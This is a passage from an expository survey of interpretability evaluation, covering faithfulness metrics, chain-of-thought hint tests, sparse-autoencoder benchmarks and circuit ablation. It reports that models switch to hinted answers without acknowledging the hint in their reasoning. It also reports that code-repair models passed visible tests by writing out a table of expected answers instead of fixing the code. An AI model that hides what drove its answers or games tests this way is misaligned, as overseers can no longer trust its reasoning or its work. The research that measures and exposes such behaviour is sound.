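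*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared metrics on models that classify table rows and found that the metrics disagreed there too, leaving users unsure which explanation is most faithful. The attribution methods themselves also disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because the methods' attributions differ this much, the choice of metric can affect which method people choose.

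### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to these metrics, raised in the first section, is that deleting words creates unnatural inputs. If the sufficiency test reduces the film review to "understands amazingly", the evaluator can't tell how much of the change in the output comes from the missing words and how much from the odd phrasing. Sarpong and Commey list unnatural inputs as a cause of failure in attribution methods too, since many of them also alter the input.

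One repair is to retrain. The evaluator removes the highlighted features from the training data as well as the test data, trains a new model and checks how much accuracy it has lost. The new model is used to incomplete inputs, so they no longer surprise it. Another repair is in-distribution replacement, which fills each gap with something that fits the features that remain. Writing S for the features kept, the two kinds of replacement compute

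plain replacement: average of f(x_S, X′), with X′ drawn without regard to x_S

in-distribution replacement: average of f(X) over realistic inputs X in which X_S = x_S

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. The second is also harder to compute, because the evaluator has to estimate how the missing features vary given the others.

Both repairs can change the question. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A model outputs the value of the first feature and ignores the second, and the input to explain has both features at 1.

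| Highlight | Sufficiency, plain (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness, plain (high is best) | Sufficiency, in-distribution | Comprehensiveness, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With plain replacement, both metrics correctly score feature 1 higher, although they test a combination that never occurs in the data. With in-distribution replacement, the evaluator always restores the missing feature to 1, because the two features always match. The two highlights then get the same scores, even though the model uses only one of the features. Retraining also hides the difference, because a new model trained without feature 1 would learn to use feature 2 and lose no accuracy, so feature 1 would seem unimportant. The repaired tests measure what information the data contain, which helps in choosing which measurements to collect but doesn't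 show which feature this particular model uses.

The repairs do not necessarily bring metrics closer together. In the example, in-distribution replacement gives feature 1 a perfect sufficiency score and the worst possible comprehensiveness, a gap that plain replacement did not produce. Metrics can also disagree when no altered input is unnatural. If all 16 combinations of features in the previous section's four-feature model were common in the training data, the three metrics would still produce three different winners. Chan and colleagues tried neither repair, so their results do not show how much of the disagreement was caused by unnatural inputs.

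### Faithfulness against similarity to reference explanations

The metrics so far are all meant to measure faithfulness. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (*CAuSE*, 2025) measured both faithfulness and plausibility on the same written explanations and reported a trade-off. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to explain the decisions of classifiers that process an image and a text together. A baseline version learned only to imitate reference explanations. The CAuSE version also learned to reproduce the classifier's answers, including those it gives when researchers swap some of its internal activations between inputs.

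To measure faithfulness, the researchers shifted the classifier's internal representation of an input until its answer changed, then checked whether the explainer's answer changed to match. The composite score combines this match with the share of cases in which the explainer produced a usable answer. They measured plausibility with two text similarity scores: BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference explanation, and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. People wrote the references for two of the three datasets. For the third, a set of possibly hateful memes, GPT-4o wrote them and the researchers checked them by hand.

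| Dataset and classifier | Faithfulness, baseline | Faithfulness, CAuSE | BLEU-4, baseline | BLEU-4, CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images, VisualBERT | 11.4 | 40.2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Questions about images, FLAVA | 41.5 | 44.9 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Hateful memes, CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 52.7 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

CAuSE had the higher composite score in all 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, and its BLEU-4 was lower in 11 and equal in one. The size of this trade-off varied. On the memes, faithfulness rose by 34 points with almost no loss of similarity, while with FLAVA it rose by 3 points and most of the similarity was lost. If faithful explanations were simply less like human ones, we would expect larger gains in faithfulness to come with larger losses of similarity.

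Some of the loss may just reflect less fluent writing. Two annotators rated explanations of one classifier's decisions, and CAuSE averaged 2.79 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.09 for the baseline. They rated CAuSE slightly higher, 2.49 against 2.29, on whether the explanation coherently justified the classifier's answer. So lower similarity to a reference doesn't necessarily mean that an explanation makes less sense to a reader.

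The faithfulness score also has a gap, because it checks the explainer's answer but not its reason. In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed a storm. The baseline's explanation mentioned the sky and the clouds, while CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think this may expose a shortcut in the classifier, but CAuSE's matching "yes" is no evidence that the classifier relied on the lack of colour. Testing that would require a colour version of the same picture.

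### Counting admissions in chains of thought

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A common way to test its faithfulness is to add a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that influence. Researchers usually use a program or another language model to judge whether it does.

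Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much the choice of judge matters. The data came from 12 open-weight models with between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions with five types of hint. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and ran three classifiers on all of them:

- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", rated 74.4% of the cases as faithful.
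- A pipeline that applied the same patterns and sent the remaining cases to a majority vote of three language models rated 82.6% as faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% as faithful.

The gap between the last two depended heavily on the type of hint. Young measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

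| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests the answer) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (the answer appears in data about the question) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical (the answer comes from illicit access) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader (the answer appears in grading code) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

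For sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. But the pipeline called nearly everything faithful and Sonnet about half, so they would have agreed on about 54% by chance, which leaves a kappa of only 0.06. The disagreements also ran almost entirely one way, with 883 cases that only the pipeline called faithful and 2 that only Sonnet did. (Young's rates by hint type for the text patterns alone average about 82%, which does not fit the overall 74.4%. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent.)

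Most of these 883 cases depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model might write that a professor suggested B, and that it also arrived at B after analysing the chemistry. The pipeline rates this case as faithful because its text patterns match the mention of the professor. Sonnet rates it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis, not the professor, as the reason. Sonnet's verdict has some logic, since the model gave a different answer without the professor's suggestion. But the pipeline is more useful to a person checking the chain of thought for outside influence, because that person would want to know about the mention.

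Young concludes that the gap is not measurement error, because some classifiers measure mention of the hint and others measure dependence on it. This explanation fits the sycophancy results well, but probably not all the others. In one metadata case, the model wrote that its answer best matched the "expected format". The text patterns missed this, while Sonnet counted it as an indirect reference to the hint. This disagreement may just be about what the sentence meant. Young had no human labels to settle such cases, and none of the classifiers can detect whether the hint affected the model's internal computation.

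The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 swap order, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.55. Young reports a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, which is too wide to establish how closely the rankings agree.

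For DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, had reported 39%, using different prompts and another version of the model. Young advises against comparing figures from studies that used different classifiers, and recommends reporting a range from at least two classifiers instead of a single rate.

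### Editing an explanation to see if the answer follows

Other metrics for written reasons involve changing the text instead of having a judge read it. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two of these metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for their own answers.

The first metric averages three scores. One is the share of questions, generated from the explanation, that the explanation contains enough information to answer. Another measures whether the model changes its answer after reading a version of the explanation rewritten to support a different option. The last measures whether the model recognises that it lacks information when the researchers remove the words it had named as important. The second metric uses a single test, in which the model edits its explanation as little as possible to support another answer.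 The explanation passes if the model then gives that answer.

The first metric gives a number from 0 to 1, and the second gives a pass or fail. To compare them, Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful on the first metric if it scored at or above the 75th percentile. The counts below are averages over the four models.

| Dataset | Explanations | Disagreement | Faithful on the first metric only | Faithful on the second metric only |
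|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 310 | 48% | 104 | 46 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 168 | 46% | 48 | 29 |
| SNARKS (sarcasm) | 181 | 51% | 42 | 50 |
| Boolean expressions | 250 | 53% | 65 | 67 |
| Causal judgement | 190 | 53% | 32 | 70 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 250 | 52% | 119 | 10 |

About half of all explanations passed one metric and failed the other, even though both metrics include a test of whether the answer follows an altered explanation. On ECQA, more explanations passed the first metric than the second for all four models. The direction of the difference was consistent across models only on ECQA, e-SNLI and GSM8K, although Dhaini and colleagues describe it as consistent within each dataset. On SNARKS, 83 of Mistral-7B's explanations passed only the first metric and 5 passed only the second, while for Llama-8B the counts were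 16 and 83.

The cutoff may partly explain the direction. A 75th-percentile cutoff should pass about a quarter of the explanations, but on ECQA, 42% of Llama-70B's explanations counted as faithful on the first metric alone. Presumably, many explanations tied at the cutoff and all of them passed. A slightly higher cutoff could therefore have changed the counts considerably.

The disagreement rates also need a comparison with chance, which the paper does not make. If a metric passes a share a of the explanations and an unrelated metric passes a share b, they disagree on a share

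a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Two unrelated metrics would produce a rate of exactly 50% if at least one of them passes half of the explanations. Rates near 50% could therefore come from unrelated metrics, but we would need the pass rates of both to be sure.

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether the choice of metric matters in practice. They put six worked examples with explanations into a prompt and measured the model's accuracy on new questions. On GSM8K, choosing examples that scored well on the first metric raised average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over choosing at random, while the second metric made almost no difference. That average includes both a gain of 37 points for Llama-70B and a loss of 41 for Mistral-7B.

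These gains cannot show which metric measures faithfulness better because, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned, a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Here the models had first answered the example questions wrongly and then written explanations for the correct answers. On ECQA, the examples that scored worst on the second metric helped more, on average, than those that scored best.

### Tracing information from the prompt to the answer

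Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted metrics that do not need a planted hint. They ask whether the information that determines the answer passes through the chain of thought or goes straight from the prompt to the answer. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. They require three properties:

- Sufficiency means that C determines A. The metric is H(A|C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for a separate language model that reads only C.
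- Completeness means that P adds nothing about A once C is known. The metric is the change in the model's answer probabilities when it can't look back at the prompt while answering.
- Necessity means that the model needs C. The metric is the change in the answer probabilities when it can't look back at the chain of thought.

The completeness metric resembles what DeYoung and colleagues call sufficiency, because both compare the full input with the explanation alone. A chain of thought can have one property without the others. For example, a model might pick B because of a hint and then write an argument that ends in B. The argument would be sufficient, since anyone could get the answer from it, but it would not be necessary, since the model had already picked B.

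Jia and colleagues measure the changes in probability with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They also propose gradient versions of completeness and necessity. If g is how strongly a tiny change in a token (a word or piece of a word) would affect the answer, then

prompt share = sum of g over the prompt / sum of g over all tokens

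chain-of-thought share = sum of g over the chain of thought / sum of g over all tokens

A low prompt share indicates completeness and a high chain-of-thought share indicates necessity.

One check of the metrics compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sufficiency metric and both gradient metrics also favoured Qwen3-8B, but the KL version of necessity favoured the DeepSeek model by a statistically significant margin.

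One possible reason is redundancy, as in the OR example. If a model could get the same answer from either the prompt or the chain of thought, hiding the chain of thought changes little, even if the model normally uses it. Jia and colleagues conclude only that the metric has a bias and is unreliable on its own.

The KL version of completeness works poorly when the model is nearly certain of its answer. The divergence is then roughly −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives the same answer without access to the prompt. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, although in both cases the model almost never gives the same answer without the prompt. In a model trained to repair computer code, Jia and colleagues found that this score varied irregularly with the model's certainty, while the prompt share changed more smoothly. They therefore use the gradient metrics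 as their main measures.

The evidence for that choice is limited. Two models give only one pair to rank, so an invalid metric would still have an even chance of ordering them correctly. Testing many questions makes the difference between these two models more certain, but it doesn't rule out that the metric reflects something else that differs between them, such as the length of their chains of thought. If every token had the same g, a chain of thought three times as long as the prompt would have three times the prompt's share, and lengthening it would raise the necessity score without making any step more important.

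The metrics also disagreed when Jia and colleagues used them to compare training methods. In the code-repair task, models learned to pass the visible tests by writing out a table of the expected answers instead of fixing the program. The method that let only the chain of thought directly shape the model's updates had the best sufficiency score. Two other methods had the best necessity scores, one that blocked the answer's direct access to the prompt during updates and one that added adversarial disturbances to the model's representation of the prompt. All three made models more likely to reveal the table in their chain of thought.

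### What agreement between metrics can establish

Low agreement does not show which metric is faulty, or whether any is. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes not having a model's true rationale as a main challenge in comparing metrics. Chan and colleagues suggest testing metrics on simple models such as linear regression, where researchers can read the correct explanation directly from the model. That would catch some faulty metrics, but a metric that passes could still fail on a neural network, because features in a linear model do not interact, and interactions caused the reversals in the four-feature example.

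Shanklin and colleagues think convergence between metrics is a sensible test only once people agree on exactly what to measure. Two ways of estimating the same in-distribution replacement should converge, and if they don't, at least one estimate is poor. Young's pipeline and Sonnet need not converge, because a chain of thought can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason.

High agreement can also be misleading. The prompt, chain-of-thought and answer shares add up to 1, so if the answer's share stays at 10%, every point the prompt loses goes to the chain of thought. The completeness and necessity scores would then agree perfectly, whether or not g measures anything useful. Metrics that delete words can likewise agree because the same unnatural inputs distort them all.

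Agreement between metrics is better evidence when they are unlikely to fail in the same way, as in an experiment by Jia and colleagues. They trained models on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, then changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the chain of thought to see which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the prompt increasingly dominated. With three of their four modified methods, the chain of thought mattered about as much as the prompt or more. Those methods also improved the gradient scores and made models mention the hint more often. A count of mentions does not depend on gradients or on the length-sensitive shares.

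## Comparing scores across sparse autoencoders

The metrics discussed so far each score an explanation of a single output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a dictionary of thousands of features that researchers can reuse in many explanations. They usually score the dictionary as a whole. Many SAE designs exist, and which one scores best can depend on the metric.

### The scores an SAE receives

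An SAE has two halves. The decoder builds a copy of the activations x by adding up the feature directions vᵢ, each multiplied by how active its feature is. The encoder computes those activity levels:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is active only when wᵢ·x is large enough. The vector wᵢ controls when the feature is active, and vᵢ controls what it adds to the copy.

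Training rewards an accurate copy and few active features. Sparsity is the average number of features active on each token, and reconstruction error is the average squared distance between x and its copy. Researchers also run the model on the copy and measure its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal loss, H₀ is its loss when x is replaced with zeros, and H* is its loss when x is replaced with the SAE's copy of x. If H = 2.5, H₀ = 12.5 and H* = 2.7, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

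An SAE could do well on all of these and still be useless. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature, by giving each possible input its own entry. That would explain nothing, so their benchmark adds seven other scores to loss recovered.

| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well with the SAE's copy? |
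| Description score | Does a written description predict where a feature fires? |
| Sparse probing | Can one feature identify a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment? |
| Absorption | Does a feature for "starts with S" miss some S words because other features have taken them over? |
| RAVEL | Can editing features make the model place Paris in Japan but still link it to French? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing features remove dangerous biology knowledge and leave other knowledge intact? |
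| Spurious correlation removal | Does deleting a few gender features stop a classifier from confusing gender with profession? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting the features for one category leave the detection of other categories intact? |

### How a description score is computed

SAEBench uses a language model both to write the descriptions and to test them. For each feature, the steps are:

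1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Pick 15 passages, of which 10 have the strongest activations and 5 are drawn with probability proportional to activation. Mark the words on which the feature fires.
3. Have a language model read these passages and write a short description of what activates the feature.
4. Pick 14 new passages, of which 2 have very strong activations, 2 are drawn in proportion to activation and 10 are random. Shuffle them and leave the words unmarked.
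5. Give a language model the description and have it list the passages in which it expects the feature to fire. The score is the share of the 14 passages that it gets right.

The SAE's score is the average over a sample of its features. When none of the 10 random passages activates a rare feature, a judge that always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 71%, so the useful range is only 71% to 100%.

None of these steps uses the decoder direction vᵢ or anything the model does after the feature fires, so replacing vᵢ with a different direction would not change the description score.

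### Architectures that win on some scores and lose on others

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs varied in architecture (seven types), dictionary size (about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features) and number of active features per token (between 20 and 1,000). The architectures differ mainly in how they keep features inactive. For example, the original ReLU design penalises total activation, while TopK keeps only the k most active features. The Matryoshka design nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to learn broad and specific concepts together.

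In the largest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka had a worse combination of sparsity and loss recovered than TopK and BatchTopK, a variant of TopK. But with 40 to 200 active features, it was the best architecture on five of the eight scores: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. ReLU was the worst on loss recovered, yet the best on sparse probing when it had more than 200 active features. (The probing scores were noisy and close together, so that win is weak evidence.)

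Absorption shows how training for sparsity can make features worse. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature would activate both on a text about pigs. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal, except pigs", only one activates. This makes the dictionary sparser, but anyone who uses the "mammal" feature to find texts about mammals will miss those about pigs.

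Larger dictionaries generally had better description scores and recovered more loss. However, absorption got worse in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal also got worse in most architectures but generally improved in Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split broad concepts into many narrow features. A narrow feature may be easy to describe, but deleting the whole concept requires finding all of its features. Matryoshka's advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents the concepts poorly.

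Using fewer active features also often improved description scores, while using more improved reconstruction, RAVEL and absorption. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared 246 of the benchmark's SAEs and found a rank correlation of −0.66 between loss recovered and description score. They interpreted this as a trade-off, but the SAEs had different numbers of active features, which probably explains much of the correlation, and larger dictionaries improved both scores.

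They also found a correlation of 0.97 between loss recovered and RAVEL, even though Matryoshka leads on RAVEL and trails on loss recovered. These results can both be true because adding active features raises both scores in nearly any SAE, which produces a high correlation overall. Architectures with similar numbers of active features can still rank differently on the two metrics.

### Description scores and steering in 90 SAEs

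People steer a model's output towards a concept by amplifying a feature, which they often pick by its description. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better description scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B), five architectures (ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK) and six sparsity levels. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and took its input from a middle layer of its model.

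They averaged SAEBench's description score over 100 random features per SAE. To steer with a feature, they added its decoder direction to the activations while the model followed an instruction:

steered x = x + α·m·v

Here m is a scale for the feature, such as its maximum activation, and α is the steering strength. They tried six strengths on five instructions, then tested the best one on five more. GPT-4o-mini gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, fitted the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

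Kendall's tau between the two scores was 0.30 across all 90 SAEs, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the better description score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Tau varied most by sparsity, but also by model, from 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.46 for Qwen, and by architecture, from −0.20 for Gated to 0.42 for JumpReLU.

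| Active features per token | Tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row contains only 15 SAEs. The paper lists ranges of roughly −0.37 to 0.37 as confidence intervals, but they are the taus expected by chance if the scores were unrelated. Only the 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs falls outside its range. The downward trend is suggestive, but there is little evidence that the relationship reverses at 520 active features, which is more than researchers normally use. Each row also mixes three models, so a tau could be high just because one model's SAEs do better on both scores.

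Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best by amplifying each one after the words "From my experience," and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. The average steering score stayed low on a scale that runs to 2, but keeping the features with the largest changes raised it from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma-2-9B.

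After this selection, they report a tau of −0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.07, and conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes for the best features. But this tau compares the description score with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the steering score itself. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.30. The first still steers better, but its score improved by 100% and the second's by 200%. If the first also has the better description score, the pair lowers tau. The description scores were also averages over random features, so the result does not show whether the selected features had good descriptions.

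Both scores also relied on language models as judges, which could make tau too high or too low. The judge apparently checked the steered text for the concept in the feature's written description. A bad description would then lower both scores, making them look more closely related than they are. Random errors by the judge would make them look less closely related.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how large such errors can be. They scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time, then calculated the share of the variance in scores that came from stable differences between features. For a test much like SAEBench's, the share was 82% on Pythia-160M and 93% on the larger Apertus-8B when they only reworded the descriptions. When they drew a new random set of example passages, it fell to 18% and 7%. The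 ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much more stable, which helps a study like Wang and colleagues' that compares averages. However, architecture accounted for at most 11% of the variance on any metric, so the differences between those averages may be small too.

### Where a feature fires and what it causes

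Better judges would not remove all of the disagreement, because the two scores test different halves of the SAE. The description score depends on when the encoder activates the feature, while the steering score depends on how the decoder direction affects the rest of the model.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these two roles separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. The output score is how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the list's top-ranked token, with extra weight for a high rank.

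One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". "The word primary" is therefore a good description of where the feature fires but a poor one of what it makes the model write. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it made the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair, although the feature did not activate most strongly on words for hair.

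These examples fit a pattern across 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near 0, while those in the last third tended to have low input scores and high output scores. Few features scored high on both. Wang and colleagues used SAEs from just under halfway through these two models, where output scores are low, so the weak correlation they found may not apply to later layers.

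Selecting features by output score improved steering on a standard benchmark, which also uses language-model judges. On Gemma-2-9B, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold gains over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered results. They describe the gain as two- to threefold because they compare against the lower SAE scores published by the benchmark's creators. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

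A description can also cover both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Neither fact is enough to explain the feature alone, but together they suggest that it helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

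They tested descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should and should not activate the feature, and the description passed if the first group activated it more. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one written with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to choose the set that matched the description. Descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and those based on the feature's effects usually did better on the output test. For one group of Gemma-2 SAEs, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time using descriptions based on activating passages and 55–57% using those based on effects. Guessing would give 33%. Descriptions that combined all three sources of evidence (activating passages, promoted tokens and measured changes in output) consistently beat those based on one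 source in both tests, except that one optimised method scored slightly higher on the input test.

Steering tests also need a control, because a strong push in any direction can change what a model writes. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do SAE research, compares each steered output with unsteered output and with output steered by the same amount in a random direction. A feature gets credit only for expressing the concept more than the stronger of the two controls does.

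### Similar text that does not activate the feature

A description can also be misleading about where a feature fires. SAEBench takes its positive examples from passages that activated the feature, so it rarely tests passages that fit the description but don't activate the feature. Such passages appear only if they are among the 10 random passages.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these misses directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. They left out the feature's written description because a vague one could produce unsuitable passages and make a good feature look unreliable.

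Across 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, the correlation between sensitivity and description score was only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. Such features are rare, but a missed passage could be serious if someone used a "harmful request" feature to catch harmful requests.

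The new passages might have been poor imitations, so annotators compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. Of the new passages that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from passages that did activate it, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. Poor imitations therefore can't explain most of the misses.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAEBench architectures, including Matryoshka. Description scores show the opposite trend. Absorption is one possible cause of the fall in sensitivity, since larger dictionaries have more specific features that can fire in place of general ones. The sizes of these drops are less certain, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that did not fire reliably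 on shortened passages, which removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

### Averages that hide the most active features

An SAE's average description score gives every feature equal weight, even though some are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang argue that this can hide serious faults. In their framework, a good dictionary consists of "atomic interpretable units", with features and concepts matching one to one. From this they derive five requirements: features should not duplicate each other, they should together cover all the concepts, each should represent a single concept, none should be permanently inactive, and few enough should be active on each input for a person to follow.

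They ranked features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation:

dominance = average over inputs of |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + …)

Zhang and Wang also used a harder description test, in which a judge read a description and three passages, then ranked the passages by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Across their benchmark of more than 600 SAEs, judges were right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not statistically significant for the Gated and JumpReLU architectures. But they also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, where they did not need a judge. In 71 of those SAEs, dominant features matched single concepts significantly less well than other features did.

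Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Dominance only measures activation, and a very active feature can still have little effect on the output, so dominant features may not be the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, although Zhang and Wang describe them that way.

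In one redundant pair from an SAE on Pythia-160M, the first feature fires on "the" and the second on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text they fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, so accurate descriptions of when they fire would make them seem unrelated. But their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, both usually raised the score of the same test word, "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. Someone who deleted only one of these features because of its effect on the output would leave the other, which had a similar effect in these prompts.

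## Intervention experiments on circuits

Even an accurate description of a feature doesn't explain how the model gets from a prompt to an answer. Researchers test whether a circuit explains this by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. The result depends on what they replace the ablated parts with, and a different replacement can change which of two circuits scores higher.

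### The indirect object identification circuit

The most studied example is the GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) from *Interpretability in the Wild*. In a sentence where John and Mary go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model has to supply "Mary", the name that appears only once. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. The heads find the names, discount the repeated one and output the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes Name Mover heads, which copy the answer, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong name.

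To measure faithfulness, the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit and calculated

logit difference recovered = 100% × (circuit's score for "Mary" − circuit's score for "John") / (full model's score for "Mary" − full model's score for "John")

If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the circuit scores "Mary" 3 points above, the circuit recovers 75% of the difference. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit recovered 87%.

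The completeness and minimality tests both involve removing groups of heads. For example, if removing the Name Mover heads lowers the circuit's performance more than the full model's, the circuit is incomplete, because the model must contain something the circuit lacks, such as backup heads. A head with a backup can look useless when removed alone, so a circuit can pass the minimality test without being locally minimal as Hadad and colleagues define it. "Interpretability in the Wild" concludes that the faithfulness, completeness and minimality scores support its circuit but also point to gaps in it.

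### Replacement values

The simplest way to ablate a head is to replace its output with zeros. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over many other prompts, and resampling uses its output on a single other prompt. For IOI, the other prompts contain three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". An average over such prompts keeps the information they share, such as that a name should come next, but not which name the original prompt repeats. Zeros remove both kinds of information, so a circuit has to supply more of the information itself to pass.

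*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. It then retested the IOI circuit, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Choice | Original procedure | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole components (nodes) | Connections between components (edges) | Substantially higher |
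| Replacement value | Average over three-name prompts | Value from one three-name prompt | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
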